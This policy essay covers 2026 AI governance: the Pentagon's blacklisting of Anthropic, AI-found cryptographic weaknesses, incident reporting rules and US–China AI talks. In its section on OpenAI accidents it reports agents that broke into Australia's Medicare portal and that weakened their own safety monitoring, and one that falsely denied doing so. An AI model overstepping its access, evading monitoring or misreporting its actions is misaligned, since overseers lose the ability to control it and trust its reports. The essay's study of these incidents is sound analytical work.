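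Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not describe a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the narrower reading with the record of what Congress said about the law, and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary.

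On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's supply chain.

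### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce those laws, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and the accusation had some basis. According to Michael, the company's leaders had said in December that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander can hardly plan an operation that depends on a company granting an exception by phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

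Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But refusing to sell a model is different from vetoing its use, because the Pentagon could buy from other developers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. If one developer got so far ahead that the armed forces could not do without its model, a refusal would work much like a veto, and a few executives would hold a dangerous amount of power. The Pentagon's argument is therefore likely to get stronger if the leading laboratories pull away from the rest.

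Anthropic had a different reason for each of its two limits. For one, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Mistakes would add up if many drones used the same system. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 targeting decisions were wrong, a crew making ten decisions a day would make a mistake about every 100 days, but 1,000 drones making ten decisions each would make ten mistakes a day. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so many drones could make the same mistake at once, perhaps near the border of a nuclear power. People make mistakes too, and a machine that made fewer would save lives. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Claude would make fewer, because Anthropic based its opinion on its own training and testing.

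Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. These records revealed little about most people when nobody had time to read them. If an analyst needed a week to piece together one person's life, checking a million people every year would take about 20,000 analysts. With a model, a handful of staff could do it. Each purchase may be lawful even though Congress never considered what the combined records could reveal, so a promise to obey existing law offers limited protection.

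Those 20,000 analysts would also have been a safeguard, since some of them might refuse an improper order or tell a newspaper about it. Soldiers restrain a would-be dictator in a similar way, because a coup fails if too many of them refuse to take part. Software that monitors opponents and weapons that need no soldiers would let a leader act without the consent of either group. Making these systems more reliable would increase the danger.

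### What rival firms accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses for classified work a few days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" but said it had the same two limits as Anthropic. Its published weapons clause barred its models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause prohibited less than Anthropic's. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose, under terms that discourage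 both uses but give it no right to block them.

OpenAI also said it would run its models from the cloud and keep its own safety filters in place. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this "safety theater", though OpenAI had just taken his customer. If the filters work as OpenAI described, they give it more practical power to stop a request than Anthropic ever had over the military's copies of Claude. By the majority's reasoning, the filters could also count as manipulation, but the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI, which had agreed to its clause.

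Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. So did the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that Anthropic later left over chip exports. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries also filed in support, so the security establishment was evidently divided about what served security.

### Whether the refusal was good business

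The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of the $65 billion in yearly revenue that Anthropic passed later in 2026. But Amodei refused two days after Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon, a step that could have cost it far more. Anthropic says that the designation lost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before its public share offering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had reason to make the damage sound large, because it was trying to win a lawsuit. Still, after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported.

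Anthropic also benefited from keeping its limits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over her company's deal. Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful laboratory, so abandoning its two best-known limits under threat might have driven both away. Nobody has compared these benefits with the lost business. Anthropic's valuation rose greatly that spring, but its models also became much more capable, so keeping the limits may not explain the rise.

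Commercial interest alone would probably have led Anthropic to accept the military's terms. OpenAI, Google and xAI were selling similar products to the same customer, and all reached agreements. Anthropic differed mainly because of its leaders' and staff's convictions and the reputation built on them. Those can change with a few resignations or a bad year, and the company had already dropped most of its military restrictions before refusing to drop the last two.

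The military's interests explain its demand, since armed forces dislike equipment that comes with conditions, but the punishment is harder to explain that way. A department worried only about unreliable software could have changed supplier, and a government that really feared sabotage would not have let the National Security Agency use Mythos weeks later. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. A large buyer gains from frightening its other suppliers out of setting terms, but that gain has little to do with protecting the country.

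### Civil liberties and catastrophe

Much of the harm at stake in this dispute was serious but not catastrophic. Mass surveillance wrongs the people being watched even if the government that orders it loses the next election. A drone that kills the wrong family causes irreparable harm, but not on the scale of mass death. The danger becomes catastrophic if surveillance helps a government ensure that it never loses another election, or if a machine's error starts a war between nuclear powers.

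Anthropic's limits addressed the first kind of harm more than the second. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners, although a government could use the same tools to help an allied dictator stay in power. They also allowed offensive cyber operations, and an attack on a rival's power grid or military networks might be more likely to start a major war than anything the two limits prohibited.

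Even so, the limits were probably safer than no limits, chiefly because they made it a little harder for a small group to seize power. They would do more harm if a rival such as China gained a decisive military advantage from autonomous weapons, but Anthropic was withholding only its own model from uses it considered premature. The benefit was also small, because the Pentagon could get much the same abilities elsewhere. Limits that Congress wrote into law would bind every supplier. They would also meet the Pentagon's objection, because elected representatives would have set them.

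## Telling the public about dangerous capabilities and incidents

Lawmakers can set limits only on dangers they know about, and most information about frontier models comes from the companies that build them and the agencies that test them. Companies tend to hide what would reduce their sales or help a competitor, while states hide what would help a rival or what their own spies can use. In 2026 both disclosed more than one would expect from these interests, but often late or without the most useful details.

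### Government, experts and everyone else

A warning about AI can go to the government, outside experts or the public, and each can do something different with it.

| Audience | What it can do | Why a firm might not tell it | Why a state might not tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Order a repair, warn the operators of essential services | Officials might take the product off the market | One agency may want to exploit what another would repair |
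| Outside experts | Check the claim, design a repair | They might expose trade secrets or embarrassing mistakes | They might tell colleagues abroad |
| The public | Change supplier, press for new laws | Customers might leave or sue | Rivals read the news too |

Firms voluntarily disclose some dangers when the warning is also good advertising, as it was for Mythos Preview. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking features at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure governments about risk and investors about growth before selling shares to the public. Accidents, such as a model breaking into somebody's computers, are much harder to use as advertising, so firms have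 less reason to disclose them voluntarily.

A state gains from disclosure when the weakness also affects its own computers or when it wants to embarrass a rival, as American agencies did with their September advisory on Chinese distillation.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods, relies on different problems that future quantum computers should not be able to solve either. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the older methods while testing unreleased models, and they told the US government first.

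On 2 December, in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Google, backed the call that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, called such an NSA warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

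The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA". Britain kept its 2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems.

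On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published their own account in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that they had closely consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", and that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they would move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They did not explain whether the companies or the government had wanted each detail kept secret.

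Nobody had officially named the weakened algorithms, so experts guessed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected several of the guesses. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method for securing websites, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than believed but that RSA might be adequate for now. He based this partly on guidance in which the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI,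 Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, 2026).

Independent experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) was more worried about the panic, because replacing encryption in a hurry costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they broke that promise.

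### What to withhold

The case for withholding the method is strong, because an attacker who had it could read private messages or forge digital signatures until everyone had changed their encryption, which will take years. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker. According to Whitehouse, only states were likely to be able to use the discovery, and a state's mathematicians can study the NSA's guidance as closely as Valsorda did. A hospital's IT staff may not be able to, and they need to know which machines to replace first. But naming the algorithms officially would save foreign mathematicians from chasing false leads, and everyone will have to move to post-quantum methods anyway. Naming them would probably have been slightly safer, though someone who knew the details of the attack might reasonably disagree.

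Waiting also puts more messages at risk, because new encryption can't protect messages recorded before it was adopted. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it published attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody in danger. Publication also let outsiders check the results. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could run the HAWK attack for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result, a subtler gain in speed, was harder to check.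 Even when a computer has verified the proof of such a result, a human expert may need to confirm that the theorem means what it is intended to mean.

In December outsiders could not check anything, and the nearest thing to a second opinion came from a British agency that works closely with the NSA. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had subverted a NIST standard called Dual_EC_DRBG (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). The standard generated random numbers for encryption keys, and anyone who could predict those numbers could read the messages. Soghoian therefore asks whether the NSA already knew about the new weaknesses and had been exploiting them, which nobody can answer without access to classified information.

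Still, warning the public was much safer than silence, and both the companies and the NSA wanted some kind of warning. The companies depend on the weakened encryption themselves, and after the June order against Anthropic they had good reason to tell the White House first. The NSA depends on it too, since American networks use the same mathematics as foreign ones. The agency would not have had this reason to warn people if the flaw had been in equipment only a rival used.

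### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government often faces this choice with ordinary software. When officials find a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, they can report it so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret so that spies can use it. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Under rules the White House published in November 2017, the agency that finds a flaw notifies a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies then have five working days to declare an interest. Representatives of civilian, military and intelligence departments consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government could learn by exploiting it. If they cannot agree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret.

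The rules are weak. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson of the think tank New America said they were "policy not law", so any president could change them. The process also has exceptions, and Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

The public learns very little about the results. For fiscal 2023, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counted 39 flaws the government had disclosed, including ten that officials had decided to keep in earlier years. It listed the number repaired as "unknown". Zetter explained in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the law required public figures going back to 2018, but the government had by then released only one year's. A classified report to congressional committees gives the number of flaws that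 officials submit for review or exclude from it.

### EternalBlue

The NSA spent more than five years using EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former employees told *The Washington Post* that it had brought in an extraordinary amount of foreign intelligence. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA’s handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reports that some of the agency's staff thought the tool so dangerous that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The agency told Microsoft only after someone stole the tool, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

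Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May a program called WannaCry used it to infect more than 300,000 computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June the NotPetya attack also used the tool, causing damage that a White House official later estimated at about $10 billion.

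The NSA's defenders can point out that many WannaCry victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months, and might have ignored an earlier one too. But a patch released in 2012 would have had five years to spread, and new computers would have come with it installed. The tool would also have been worth much less to a thief. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* cites a claim by Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, that the agency disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws it found. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an intelligence agency has the most reason to keep the most useful flaws secret.

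AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a private collection of about 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that a flaw stays secret for five years is 0.943^5, or about 75 per cent. If AI-assisted searching raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50 per cent, it would fall to 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government must change the process because AI is about to find so many flaws. The December announcement supports this argument, since two competing companies made such discoveries within months of each other.

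When a government reports more flaws, somebody also has to repair them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said officials had oversold Gold Eagle, a federal programme for coordinating this work, but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

### Accidents at OpenAI

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, sometimes do things nobody asked for. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July, and that the company admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner.

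In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, officials had no reason to check the portal's records for other intrusions. Developers with similar agents also missed the chance to test whether theirs would do the same.

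None of this was close to a catastrophe, but small accidents are the least harmful way to learn how AI systems might escape human control. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Publishing this embarrassing result was useful because outside researchers could then try to reproduce it.

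The 19 cases reflect OpenAI's candor as well as its agents' behavior, so a competitor that has published none may have had incidents it didn't disclose. If customers and regulators punish the company that discloses the most, other companies will learn to disclose less. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which publishes the reports without names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. An AI equivalent would need a recipient that could not shut down the reporting company's product on the basis of a single report.

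### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public will get only anonymous yearly summaries of these reports, starting in 2027. The law also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers.

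The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's October cases might qualify, though a company that considers the behaviour benign can conclude that they don't. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which a company earning $65 billion a year makes in about eight minutes.

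The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The first report is due within two days for disruption of essential services, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines on developers that break the act of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company of the same size. This gives a developer a much stronger commercial reason to report. But neither California's law nor the European code would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about a breach of its own portal.

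The firms' positions on these rules roughly matched their interests. Anthropic, which already published much of what SB 53 would require, endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had urged California's governor to accept compliance with the European code or a federal testing agreement instead, which would have spared it a separate set of rules. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

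Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

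An outside auditor can find things that a company's own staff overlook or prefer not to mention, but a company that pays its auditor can replace one who is too strict. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. AI auditors would be more independent if somebody else chose them or if they had to publish their conclusions. The accord is voluntary, so a company could also stop cooperating once the White House lost interest.

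Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

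The bill fits Anthropic's commercial interest, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones and a court hearing would protect the company from another sudden shutdown. A hearing would also protect the public from arbitrary orders. But officials would have to prove an imminent danger in court, using evidence that the company mostly holds on its computers, so the hearing could work only if companies had strong duties to disclose. If the bill overrode SB 53 without replacing its incident reports, that evidence would be harder to get.

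### Tests with secret results

Government testers know things that companies do not, such as how real weapons work and which networks matter most to national defence. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests of Mythos found flaws in such systems. Publishing those flaws before they were repaired would have helped attackers, so the tests could be both useful and secret.

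Keeping test results secret does less good when the danger lies in the model itself. The developer can fix its model, but its competitors do not learn what to look for in theirs. Voters cannot tell whether officials ignored a bad result because they wanted the model or exaggerated a mild one because they disliked the company. After the June order, the public had to rely on Anthropic's description of CAISI's tests of Fable 5.

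An agency that tests a model for a dangerous ability may also want to use that ability. *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argues that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, need access to models from every American developer because nobody knows whose will be best. That may be sound military advice, but an agency that wants the best hacking model has less reason to ask the developer to make it less dangerous. A civilian body such as CAISI has less of this conflict because it doesn't carry out cyberattacks.

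Testers can also publish their assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities without giving details that would help attackers. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 and announced that it was well below the newest frontier models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*. The announcement gave defenders a rough idea of what to expect. It was also politically easy to make, since the model was Chinese and its weights were public. American officials would find it harder to publish unfavorable results for a model that their own forces use.

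Testing inside government therefore probably improves safety even when the results stay classified, as long as the testers can get a dangerous model repaired or delayed. It would improve safety more if the testers had to publish a short verdict by a fixed date and tell a congressional committee whenever officials overruled them. Governments want to hear about incidents early, while firms want to choose when to report them. The government's preference is safer, and it should last because officials are blamed for harm they were too late to prevent. The public can't rely on either to pass the news on, because doing so could reduce a firm's sales or reveal an agency's secrets.

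## Talks on AI risk between Washington and Beijing, and between rival firms

A government may hide an AI accident from its own citizens but still want to tell a rival state, which could otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI risk in 2024, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. Meanwhile, American developers have debated whether they can legally agree to slow down together. Talking has probably reduced risk, but by early December 2026 it had produced no commitment that the other side could check.

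### Geneva and Lima

The first formal meeting between the American and Chinese governments on AI risk took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

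That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised this on its own in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and neither could check the other's compliance, because that would mean inspecting the software in a rival's nuclear command system. The statement also left out the warning systems that inform a decision to launch, so a person in full control of the weapons could still act on a false alarm from an AI. But the agreement does give an officer in either country something to cite if a superior proposes to automate a launch.

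### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

Under President Trump, economic officials took over the AI talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that their dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations.

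Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, with the next exchange due in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

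Trade talks provide the regular meetings between senior officials that the Geneva meeting did not lead to. But they make AI safety one item in a larger bargain. Xi wanted looser chip controls that week, and an American president might be tempted to offer them in return for coal purchases or a safety pledge. A quarrel over something else could also end the dialogue. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

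### What the Shenzhen summit produced

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

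Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced a second point of agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI could not act by itself in "major military actions". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor would break the first rule but probably not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained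 how the pledge will work.

The pledge resembles Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon had punished the company for keeping. But the pledge is looser because it covers only major military actions, and a drone picking out and killing one soldier would hardly count as one.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due by November. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no date for it. AsiaOne and BigGo Finance do not mention the exchange in their accounts of the summit. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's (2026) commentary in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described it as set for that month. The known results from Shenzhen are therefore two loosely worded principles. Trump and Xi plan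 to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel would need

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes found the same gap seven weeks later, and added that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. Chinese officials apparently wanted to settle some of this at talks in November. A person involved in the negotiations told the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian that the talks would take up specific problems (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account expected these to include what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report one, and what happens if a side fails to do so.

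The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal shows what such a channel might do. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese hospital's computers instead, Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion from American machines and might have suspected the NSA. A call from Washington within the hour could have calmed them, but a delay of three months, roughly how long Australia waited, would have been too long. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and a company in OpenAI's position might have had no duty to tell any American official in time, since California's reporting law probably would not have covered the Medicare breach.

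The Chinese side would also have to believe the warning. A state caught hacking could falsely blame a runaway agent, so China would want to see the agent's records, which might reveal how the model works or what else the agent had been doing. China might also not take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

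Even an unreliable channel could be very valuable. To use invented numbers, suppose ten AI incidents a year spread from one country's systems to the other's, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a war through misunderstanding. The yearly chance of such a war would be about 1 in 200. If half the warnings arrived in time and were believed, it would fall to about 1 in 400. The channel would cost little more than a few trained staff and a secure line. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, before negotiating detailed duties.

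### What each government gains from its stance

On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI that is "always under human control". Meanwhile, the administration was privately proposing a formal channel, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two presidents differed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated that AI should stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*).

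Each country's stance suits its position. The United States has the strongest models, so a worldwide limit would bind its companies first. Without one, Washington can still restrict a model when it chooses, as it did with Fable 5. China is behind and would lose less from a common limit. Calling for cooperation also wins it support from countries that have no frontier models. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", an argument as much against chip controls as about safety.

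Xi's position would be the safer one if China acted on it. But almost any developer could agree to keep AI "under human control," and the phrase sets no specific limit on what Chinese companies build or publish. The more concrete proposal, to notify each other of incidents, came from an administration that says it rejects global rules. Leaders' statements about AI governance are therefore a poor guide to what their officials will agree to.

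### The Chinese threat as a lobbying argument

Chip sellers gain from calm relations with China because calm makes export licences more likely. Stan reported that Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, was expected at the state dinner for Xi, along with Apple's Tim Cook and OpenAI's Sam Altman. However, chip sellers would gain as much from a summit that allowed their shipments and ignored AI safety as from one that also addressed safety.

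Developers of AI models have often gained from alarm about China. A 2024 opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, says that Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The technology investor Marc Andreessen has said that some officials favoured regulation until he brought up China, and then agreed that American companies had to win.

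OpenAI used the same argument in its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan. It asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws, arguing that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome ones. It also asked for assurance that developers could train models on copyrighted works, and wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese companies could use such data and American ones could not. Anthropic's submission that month also cited competition with China, but in support of tighter chip controls and government testing of models. Each company's requests fitted its commercial interest fairly well.

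*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how, over two years, leading laboratories went from promising benefits for everyone to warning about Chinese dominance. Werner accepts that some of their leaders sincerely believe the warning, but points out that Chinese officials hear it too. If those officials conclude that falling behind means permanent subjection, they have reason to hurry, to steal model weights, or even to attack Taiwan and cut off America's chip supply. This argument rests on incentives, since nobody outside Beijing knows how much American lobbying affects Chinese plans, but it is plausible enough to count as a drawback of the lobbying.

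By September 2026, two of these companies had changed their message. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council to begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed that governments then build ways to verify one another's promises, followed by a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which undercut the industry's usual claim that a company in a race can't slow down.

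They still had a commercial interest in the testing and verification they proposed, which Roytburg notes a few rich companies could most easily afford. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the same meeting that control of AI by a few companies and countries was the greater danger. He said his staff had defended themselves with a Chinese open-weight model that summer because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked their requests. Rules like Amodei's would probably still make a biological catastrophe less likely, and they would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors.

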